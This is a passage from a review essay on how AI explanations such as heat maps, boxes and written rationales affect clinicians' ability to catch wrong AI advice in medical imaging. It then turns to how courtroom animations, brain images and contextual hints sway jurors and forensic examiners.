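wrong answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that means almost 7,700 judgements per group, and more in practice, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Experimenters therefore add extra errors, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and reweight the results afterwards. But people who meet many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Some groups should therefore see errors at a realistic rate, and the analysis should keep everyone who was offered a map, including those who never open it.

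## How image explanations affect radiologists and other clinicians

Doctors often follow wrong AI advice, even though they should be harder to mislead than the online volunteers in most saliency-map experiments. A radiologist can compare a highlighted patch with the rest of the film, and knows what else could cause the same shadow. Experienced doctors follow wrong advice less often, but they still follow it sometimes. In most experiments, explanations did little to stop doctors from following wrong advice. The main exception is a 2026 mammogram study in which radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw heat maps, although the study's design leaves the cause uncertain.

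### How wrong advice affects radiologists

Doctors follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram had a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

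| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misgraded more than half.

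Wrong advice can also change how radiologists search an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, was 39% with the AI and 71% without it when the AI missed the cancer. With the AI, they also fixated less often and for less time in these cases. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the 60 test mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms, so the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. False alarms had a much smaller effect on gaze. A conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports an average fixation of 0.54 seconds when the AI raised a false alarm and 0.56 seconds without AI.

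Missed cancers are especially hard to catch from an AI's explanations. An AI that marks suspicious areas leaves the film unmarked when it finds none, so the radiologist sees the word "normal" and no odd highlight that might prompt a second look.

### Explanations from a biased model

AI models often perform worse at a new hospital than at the ones that supplied their training data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) attributes this partly to models' reliance on features of a particular site or scanner. Hospitals show heat maps on the assumption that doctors will notice when a map highlights the wrong area. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023.

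The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI, and their 73.0% accuracy on these served as the baseline.

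The participants then judged six cases with the help of predictions, which came from a standard model in three cases and a systematically biased model in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to see image-based explanations as well.

| Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prediction only | With explanation |
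|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased model alone and to 63.9% when explanations were added. The researchers estimated the improvement from explanations at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy, but explanations could have recovered more than half of it or made the loss worse.

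These averages also give a rough estimate of how often a model can be biased before it stops improving clinicians' average accuracy. Suppose a hospital's model gives biased predictions in a share q of cases and standard predictions in the rest. Without explanations, the AI improves average accuracy if 2.9 × (1 − q) is greater than 11.3 × q, which means q must be below about 20%. With explanations, the limit is about 33%. The intervals are too wide to rely on either limit. A hospital would still need to test the model for serious bias, because these clinicians could not reliably compensate for it. Jabbour and colleagues likewise concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. In an accompanying editorial, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure in ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse.

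In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Some saw only the AI's suggested grade, some could also open a heat map, and some could open both a heat map and a list of attributes such as the shape and margin of a mass. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six of them by a single grade. The radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions alike, and neither kind of explanation made much difference. In a second experiment, a video about the pitfalls of AI also had little effect. The 92 radiologists were spread over several groups, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

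Neurosurgeons also gained little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, though the last increase was not significant. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the new answer was wrong 31% of the time.

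### Boxes, example images and quick agreement

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from ChestAId, a simulated AI tool. They opened each X-ray before seeing the advice, and could then accept, modify or reject the suggested diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

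Half of the experiment used local explanations, which were boxes around the areas of the film that supposedly supported the advice. The other half used global explanations, which showed the physician a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's film. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America summarises the results.

| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | Boxes on the film | Example image |
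|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped physicians more than example images when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians usually got the diagnosis wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two was not significant. Which kind did better varied from film to film. When the AI reported pneumonia on a normal film, 21% of physicians with boxes answered correctly, compared with 39% of those with examples. When the AI reported a lung nodule on a film that actually showed a broken rib, 22% answered correctly with boxes and 6.5% with examples. Only 20 to 40 physicians saw each combination, so the results for single films are imprecise.

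The researchers also wanted to know whether physicians were checking the advice, so they measured "simple trust", which they describe as "reliance without verification". They divided how far a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the AI's by the time spent considering the advice. Roughly, a physician who fully adopts the AI's diagnosis after 10 seconds scores 10% per second, and one who takes 20 seconds scores 5% per second. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and slow decisions give scores near zero whether the physician agrees or disagrees.

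Physicians had higher simple trust with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes, compared with about 23 seconds on advice with examples. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis, so asking them whether an explanation influenced them would not have revealed the change in their behaviour.

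A physician who agreed quickly may still have checked the advice, because a box shows where to look and could make checking faster than an example image would, as Fok and Weld's theory predicts. But careful checking should also reduce quick agreement with wrong advice, and physicians quickly agreed with wrong advice more often when they saw boxes. Unchecked agreement is therefore the more likely explanation, although some of the wrong diagnoses may have seemed right even after a careful check.

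The experiment had no prediction-only condition, so it cannot show whether boxes or examples were better or worse than no explanation. It also did not report what the physicians would have diagnosed without AI, so they may have made some of their errors even without the wrong advice. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, drawing tighter boxes when the simulated AI was supposed to be more confident, so the results apply to neat, professional-looking explanations. Real heat maps can be much less precise, as Saporta and colleagues found when they compared them with radiologists' outlines.

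### Sound explanations for wrong answers

Kayser and colleagues varied the type of explanation and also measured the quality of each one. They tested their X-ray system on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both. The participants believed that each condition used a different AI, but the same image classifier made all the predictions.

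Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct about the patient. The researchers then sorted the explanations into four cases, based on whether the rating was above or below the midpoint and whether the AI was right.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | "Revealing": the faults help the reader reject the answer | "Confusing": the faults lead the reader to doubt a right answer |
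| **More correct explanation** | "Misleading": the sound details support an error | "Convincing": the sound details support a right answer |

In a confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs, but the experts rated its explanations poorly. Participants did worse with these explanations than with the AI's finding alone. In a convincing case, the AI correctly identified pneumonia and its explanations had high ratings. Participants were very accurate, especially with the written explanation.

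The misleading case is the most dangerous for overseers because checking the explanation can make them more confident in the AI's mistake. Suppose the AI reports pneumonia in a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid because of heart failure, and its explanation describes a hazy area at the base of the right lung. The doctor looks at the film and sees the hazy area where the explanation places it. The description is accurate, but heart failure could have caused the same haze. Checking the explanation has made the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

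Written explanations were the most misleading type when the AI was wrong but the explanation was comparatively correct. In these cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they saw a written explanation than if they saw none. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, regardless of explanation quality, participants' accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with saliency maps and 7.3 points lower than with both.

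Text explanations also made participants more likely to stick with right answers. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with saliency maps. Overall, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions. Text seems to have made them more willing to accept the AI's finding without making them much better at judging it. This fits the persuasion view and explains why average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

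The effect of saliency maps depended more on whether the explanation's quality matched the AI's answer. In the confusing and misleading cases combined, where the two did not match, the maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with the finding alone. Text and map together did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where they did. The paper reports the gain over the finding alone as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another, both statistically significant. Perhaps readers noticed when the text and the map disagreed, or used the map to find what the text described, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities. Participants also took longer with both explanations, at 43.1 seconds per film compared with 36.0 seconds with neither.

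Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They ranked the AI with written explanations first on average and the AI with saliency maps last. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

The proportions of the four cases in this experiment are artificial because Kayser and colleagues chose films to cover the whole range of explanation quality evenly. Explanations for wrong answers usually contained fewer correct statements, so misleading cases would ordinarily be less common than revealing ones. The results show what happens in a misleading case, but a hospital would have to audit its own system to find out how often such cases occur.

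### Heat maps without the AI's answer

Some researchers have shown clinicians the heat map before the AI's diagnosis. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Participants looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first without AI, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no answer and its confidence.

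On films with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after readers saw the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's answer, and both changes were significant. A heat map without an answer is hard to interpret because the reader does not know whether the highlighted area counted for or against a fracture. If the brightest patch lies on healthy bone, the reader may also doubt a fracture somewhere else.

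The AI in this experiment was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues chose a model that had done well in the laboratory but badly on images from a real hospital, because most earlier research had studied systems that worked well. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points after they had seen both the heat map and the answer, and qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3 points. Students said the heat map had changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. After seeing the AI's answer, students said they had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

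Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, ran a similar sequence with breast lesions. Four radiologists classified 200 suspicious, biopsied lesions as benign or malignant. They were right 75.0% of the time alone and 75.3% with an occlusion heat map, which was no real improvement. When they also saw the AI's classification and its certainty, their accuracy rose significantly, to 77.8%.

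The AI alone was right on about 73% of these lesions, judging by its separate results for benign and malignant ones, so the radiologists and the AI together did slightly better than either alone. The heat map may have contributed to this, since the radiologists said they changed their minds when the AI was 70% to 80% certain and the map looked plausible. But Jungmann and colleagues didn't test the classification and certainty without the map, so the whole gain could have come from the AI's answer. When the radiologists changed a classification because of the heat map alone, 55% of the changes were wrong, compared with 37% when they had the additional information.

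### Studies in which explanations reduced errors

The strongest evidence in favour of heat maps comes from Pesapane and colleagues (*European Radiology*, 2026). According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one grade, making them wrong but not absurd.

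In some of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In other cases, they gave their own grade first, then changed a correct grade towards the AI's wrong one 33.9% of the time without heat maps and 17.2% of the time with them. These large reductions contradict the results of Jabbour and Rezazade Mehrizi.

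The design could have exaggerated the benefit of heat maps because they always came in the last reading. By then, the radiologists had seen the mammograms twice and had worked with an AI that was often wrong, so they may have become more suspicious of it or remembered some of the images. A group that read the mammograms a third time with the AI's recommendations but no heat maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

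The other feature is that the heat maps may not have matched the false grades. The researchers altered the recommendation after the model had produced it, so if they left the heat map unchanged, it still reflected the model's original output. A radiologist might notice, for example, that a map with no strong highlight accompanied a raised level of suspicion. When a model makes its own mistake, Grad-CAM calculates a map for that mistaken answer, and the radiologist may get no such clue.

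Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also found that radiologists made fewer errors with a visual aid. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion. A simulated AI labeled each film normal or abnormal. It missed cancer in four films and raised false alarms in eight. In two of the AI sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and in one they said it would delete the result. In the last session, the AI also drew a box around any area it marked as suspicious.

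| Radiologists' errors on films where the AI was wrong | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's errors made the radiologists much worse in every condition. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when boxes were added, a significant difference. But the AI had labeled these films normal, and boxes appeared only on films it labeled abnormal, so the radiologists saw no boxes on the films where they improved. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other films and left more attention for the apparently normal ones. If so, the benefit did not come from explaining the AI's errors. Practice is another possible cause, because the condition with boxes came last, after the radiologists had read the films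 three times.

Radiologists also raised fewer false alarms when they believed that the hospital would delete the AI's result (80.5% compared with 86.0%). If the result stays on file, a lawyer can later point out that the radiologist overruled it, so agreeing may feel safer. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports Dratsch's view that making doctors feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice. This is compatible with the effect of keeping records, because a record of the AI's advice makes overruling it riskier but doesn't necessarily make a doctor feel more responsible for accepting it.

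This was a very small pilot study. One of the six radiologists suspected the real purpose of the experiment, so the researchers analysed only five. Five radiologists reading four films gives 20 chances to miss a cancer in each condition, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

Two other recent studies suggest that explanations can help clinicians. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The heatmaps were unusually precise, with the hottest point inside the tumour 91% of the time, and some of the gain may have come from reading the images a second time. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from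 photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. Well-calibrated trust would produce this pattern, but the uncertainty around these figures is large.

### How much expertise protects

Experience consistently makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues found this among radiologists, and Rainey and colleagues among radiographers. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists followed the AI in 41.7% of the altered cases in which they saw its advice first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Heat maps lowered the figure for the least experienced to 20.0%, and the most experienced were still misled in about one in six altered cases. Each group had only two radiologists, so these figures may reflect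 individual habits as much as experience.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the reader's expertise. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays with or without marks on the image. The marks significantly improved diagnoses by the internal and emergency medicine physicians but not by the radiologists, who probably already know where to look. However, the title of Gaube and colleagues' paper attributes the benefit to correct advice, so the result does not show that marks help non-radiologists when the advice is wrong.

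When the advice was right, Prinster and colleagues found that boxes helped radiologists more than example images only when the AI expressed low confidence, and helped other physicians more only when it expressed high confidence. They suggest that boxes from a confident AI were especially persuasive to the non-specialists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of examples from an unsure AI. Radiologists also rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated the two more similarly. The radiologists' ratings therefore reflected some of their expertise, even though physicians in general seldom reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

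The most experienced overseers may hardly respond to AI. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in diagnosing from X-rays, who said they would change their diagnosis because of the AI in only 0.7% of cases. They disagreed completely with the heat map's location in 45.8% of the abnormal examinations, but the AI's yes-or-no answer matched their consensus in 26 of 30 examinations, so they had few reasons to switch. The researchers used that consensus as the correct answer, so the study cannot show whether sticking to their diagnoses protected the radiographers from the AI's errors or led them to keep their own.

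In the same study, radiographers trusted the AI more when its heat map agreed with what they had already found. That is a reasonable way to judge a new tool, but it helps little in the cases where oversight matters most. It will raise a radiographer's trust in the AI's answer when both have made the same mistake, and lower it when the AI has found a fracture that the radiographer missed.

Experts can recognise a bad saliency map. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic" and fell in the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust. Such distrust gives some protection against a poor explanation, but a doctor who rejects the whole model because of its maps also loses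 the benefit of its right answers.

Together, these studies suggest that expertise protects best against explanations that are visibly wrong, such as a highlight outside the organ. Expertise helps less when a real abnormality fits several diagnoses or when the AI has marked nothing.

### Trust and performance in the reviews

Reviews of the field find that explanations improve clinicians' opinions of AI more reliably than their ability to catch its errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies that measured clinicians' trust in explained AI. In five studies explanations increased trust, in three they had no effect, and in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. In one of those two, Naiseh and colleagues found that 41 doctors and pharmacists accepted recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.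 In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because some studies compared explained AI with no AI. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a success, although the AI's prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points.

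Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used procedures designed to make doctors deliberate, such as showing evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the studies that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasing detail from the AI, from a confidence score up to maps of the tumour's location. The added detail made them less accurate and did not change their trust.

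Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts more promising than heat maps, but the evidence is still limited because most studies in the review were small and had a high risk of bias. Prinster and colleagues also found that example images helped less than boxes when the advice was right and were not significantly better when it was wrong. A similar case may help only if the doctor also sees cases that support a different diagnosis.

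Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 also reported overreliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### Simulated advice, trainees and small screens

Few of these experiments closely resemble clinical work. Prinster, Dratsch, Bernstein and Rezazade Mehrizi all used simulated advice, which let them control when the AI was wrong but meant they had to invent its errors and any explanations. Radiologists drew the boxes in Prinster's study, and a senior radiologist drew the heat maps in Rezazade Mehrizi's. Experts' drawings probably make wrong advice look more credible than a blurred Grad-CAM map would, but they also make right advice easier to check, so it is hard to say whether these studies overstate or understate the danger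 of explanations from real AI systems.

The simulated systems were also wrong unusually often, in about a quarter to a third of cases in most of these studies. If that made doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, the experiments may underestimate how readily doctors accept rare mistakes in practice.

Many participants were still in training. In Prinster's study, 166 of the 220 physicians were residents, and more than half of the participants in Rainey and colleagues' larger study were students. Since experience reduces the influence of wrong advice, these studies probably overstate its effect on senior specialists. They are more informative about less experienced clinicians, who may need AI most. Kayser and colleagues chose non-specialists because such AI systems are generally considered most useful to people with medical training who are not experts in the task.

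Viewing conditions also matter. In Rainey and colleagues' larger study, 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Their accuracy before any AI feedback was 52.2%, barely better than guessing in a yes-or-no task. People who cannot see a fracture clearly have little to compare with a heat map, so they may depend on it more than they would at work. The Bernstein and Jungmann studies used diagnostic monitors but tested only five and four radiologists, respectively. None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and most removed the interruptions and time pressure of a normal shift.

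A review by Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies in which clinicians used AI with explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, Liu and colleagues reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. No study in the review followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI or gradually stopped looking at the explanations.

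## Persuasive images in courts and forensic laboratories

A heat map on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, so experiments on doctors cannot easily separate the value of that information from any extra credibility the map gains by looking scientific. Jury researchers can separate the two more easily by giving people the same testimony with and without pictures. In several experiments, computer animations changed mock jurors' judgements, but the largest studies of brain scans found little or no effect. Trained forensic examiners can go wrong even without an added picture. They may draw a different conclusion from the same evidence if they hear of a confession or see a print at the top of a computer's list.

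### Animations in mock trials

*A study of the persuasiveness of animation* (Meyer, 1999), a thesis at Iowa State University, tested whether movement is what makes forensic animations persuasive. Participants read the transcript of the trial of a woman who had shot her husband, either deliberately or by accident while the couple wrestled over a gun. One group then watched an animation of the prosecution's or the defence's version, a second saw still images from one of the animations, and a third saw no pictures. The prosecution's version matched the bullet's path through the man's body, while the defence's contradicted it.

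The prosecution's animation significantly raised people's confidence that the woman had murdered her husband intentionally, but stills from the same animation did not. This doesn't prove that the two effects differ. The defence's pictures made no significant difference, whether they moved or not. These results don't show that people are persuaded only by pictures that match the physical evidence, because the prosecution's version was always the one that matched. People may have responded to which side the pictures supported and not to whether they matched the bullet's path.

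*The use of computer generated imagery in legal proceedings* (Schofield, 2016) describes two less reassuring experiments by Kassin and Dunn, in which mock jurors had to decide whether a man who fell to his death had slipped or jumped. When the two sides used animations to show their own versions, jurors more often reached conclusions that contradicted the physical evidence.

In *Technology on trial*, Rempel and Burke (2023) gave 238 undergraduates the transcript of a fictitious second-degree murder trial. The students heard the defendant's testimony alone, with still pictures, or with a computer animation of his account. The other main testimony supported his account for some students and conflicted with it for others. Across both versions, students who saw the animation were significantly more likely to acquit (odds ratio 5.08).

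An odds ratio of five multiplies the odds of acquittal by five, not the number of acquittals. If 30% of jurors would acquit without the animation, the odds of acquittal are 0.3/0.7. Multiplying them by 5.08 gives about 2.2, or an acquittal rate of 69%. Starting from 50%, the same ratio gives 84%, and either change would reverse many verdicts.

A defendant can commission an animation of a false account as easily as of a true one. The ratio in the odds formula used earlier for convincing explanations is therefore about 1, so the animation should not change what jurors believed after hearing the testimony. It might legitimately help them if they had misunderstood the testimony. But jurors who understand an account better should also be more likely to notice that other witnesses contradict it, so better understanding does not easily explain acquittals in the conflicting version.

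Animations may also affect how jurors judge what people should have foreseen. A University of Illinois news release describes a study of 117 undergraduates in which animated re-creations could double hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was more predictable than it was. Neal Roese, a psychologist at the university, said the animations made people more punitive.

Studies in more realistic settings found weaker effects. Schofield worked on a project that ran mock trials in the Supreme Court in Sydney in 2008, where juries saw interactive reconstructions of a terrorist bombing. The reconstructions had a fairly modest influence overall, and a stronger one on people already inclined to convict. Fear of terrorism seemed to predict verdicts better than the way lawyers presented the evidence did. In Western Australia, a researcher interviewed real jurors after criminal trials.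 The style of presentation clearly influenced how they treated some forensic evidence, but the study found no harmful effect, and most jurors seemed to weigh the evidence thoughtfully. However, interviews are a weak test of persuasion because people do not always notice what has influenced them.

Claims about the power of courtroom pictures often rest on the idea that people remember what they see better than what they hear. Schofield repeats one estimate that people retain 87% of what they see and 10% of what they hear, and another of 65% and 15%. Both come from 1990 training materials for lawyers. Even if one of them were right, it wouldn't show that pictures persuade jurors, who can remember an animation perfectly without believing it.

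#### What an animation adds to testimony

An animator who shows a car coming towards a police officer has to choose its speed, its angle and its distance from the officer, all of which a witness can leave out. The Jury Expert, a publication about trials, describes a video from the case of an officer named Murtha. The video showed a suspect's car stopped in the snow. As the car began to pull back onto the road, the picture froze and turned into an animation. The viewpoint moved to just behind a digital Murtha, who was pointing a gun at the car, with its headlights apparently only a few feet away. Because the scene was frozen, a viewer could easily believe that the car was heading straight for Murtha.

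These added details may explain why the effect of animations varies. In later experiments by Dunn and colleagues, which Schofield also reviews, the results depended on how familiar viewers were with the kind of event shown. Someone who can already picture a car accident needs fewer details from an animation.

Courts distinguish between pictures that illustrate a claim and pictures that serve as evidence for it. An illustrative animation shows a version of events that someone has already settled on, while a simulation uses physical equations to work out what would have happened. In *Commonwealth v Serge*, a Pennsylvania murder case, the court did not apply the test for scientific evidence to the prosecution's animation because it illustrated an expert's reconstruction and did not come from a computer's calculations. Animations and simulations can look equally lifelike, just as a chain of thought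 can read like a justification written after the answer.

### Brain scans and decorative photographs

In 2008, McCabe and Castel published the best-known evidence that scientific pictures persuade. They gave students short articles about brain research, some with badly flawed arguments. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing maths activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the scientific reasoning more highly when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. Because the image added nothing to the argument, it seemed to persuade students by its presence alone.

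Michael and colleagues tried to build on this result but could not reproduce it reliably. In 2013 they reported ten replications in which nearly 2,000 people read a news article, with or without a brain image, and said how far they agreed with the article's conclusion. After combining their data with the original data, they concluded that the image had little or no influence on agreement.

Research on mock jurors supports the sceptics. In 2011, Schweitzer and colleagues gave 1,476 jury-eligible people written summaries of criminal cases in which an expert argued that the defendant had a mental disorder. Adding brain images to the expert's testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgements of blame. In experiments published by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues in 2015, irrelevant sentences about the brain made both good and bad explanations of psychological findings seem better.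 Adding brain scans to those sentences made no further difference. Scientific-sounding text may therefore be a greater concern than scientific-looking pictures.

Ordinary photographs can still make a claim feel true. In a 2012 study, Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to judge quickly whether each celebrity was alive or, in another group, whether each was dead. When the name was unfamiliar, a photograph of the celebrity at work made people more likely to say "true" to either claim, even though the same picture cannot be evidence for both. This is probably because a related photograph makes a claim easier to imagine, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect.

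In later experiments, Newman and colleagues found that related photographs made trivia claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without, but not when one group saw photographs with every claim and another group saw none. Michael and colleagues' replications also compared separate groups of readers, which may partly explain why they found so little effect.

These results do not support the general fear that people believe any claim with a scientific picture beside it. A brain scan printed next to an article adds no detail to the article's claim, whereas an animation depicts a specific version of a disputed event. A heat map is more like the animation because it ties the AI's output to a particular place on the film.

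### How suggestions change examiners' judgements

Forensic examiners resemble AI overseers more closely than jurors do. They compare images for a living, and software often chooses the images they compare. What they are told about a case can also change their judgments. *Thinking forensics*, a review for forensic practitioners by Edmond, Towler and colleagues, describes an experiment by Dror, Charlton and Péron. Five experienced fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined pairs of prints they had judged to match in past cases. The researchers told them that each pair came from a notorious false identification by the FBI. Four of the five contradicted their earlier decisions, either concluding that the prints did not match or saying they could not tell.

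Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners hints of a kind they might meet in ordinary casework, leading them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints. The experiment had only six examiners, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Examiners also disagree with their own past judgements when nobody gives them a hint, so the hints may not have caused all of the changes.

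Researchers have found similar effects in other forensic fields. Edmond and colleagues report that people who knew a suspect had confessed were more likely to match handwriting samples, and that anthropologists more often saw signs of injury on skeletons presented as coming from a mass grave. Suggestion can also work against the prosecution. In one experiment, people who had seen upsetting photographs of the crime scene matched fewer bite marks.

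Outside information affects judgments most when the evidence is unclear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which it influenced judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, incomplete bite marks more than clear ones, and inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones. An overseer is also most likely to need help with an unclear image, and therefore most likely to follow a bad suggestion about one.

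#### The order of computer-suggested matches

When examiners search for the source of a fingerprint, software compares it with a large database and lists similar prints, the most similar first. Dror and colleagues (2012) changed the order of these lists before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to identify it as a match, whether or not it was one. The software gave no explanation for its ranking, so this is an effect of the prediction alone.

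In real casework, the order of the software's list carries information, so it usually makes sense for an examiner to pay most attention to the top print. But a court can overestimate the evidence if it treats the examiner's conclusion as independent of the software's. Suppose the odds that a suspect left a print start at 1 to 1. The software ranks the suspect first, which is ten times as likely if the suspect is the source as if not. The examiner then declares a match, which on an independent comparison would also be ten times as likely. Together, two independent findings would raise the odds to 100 to 1. But if the examiner declared a match only because the suspect was at the top of the list, the comparison added nothing, and the odds should be 10 to 1. A hospital or company makes the same mistake if it counts an overseer's approval as a second opinion when the overseer only followed the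 AI.

#### Random scores in face recognition

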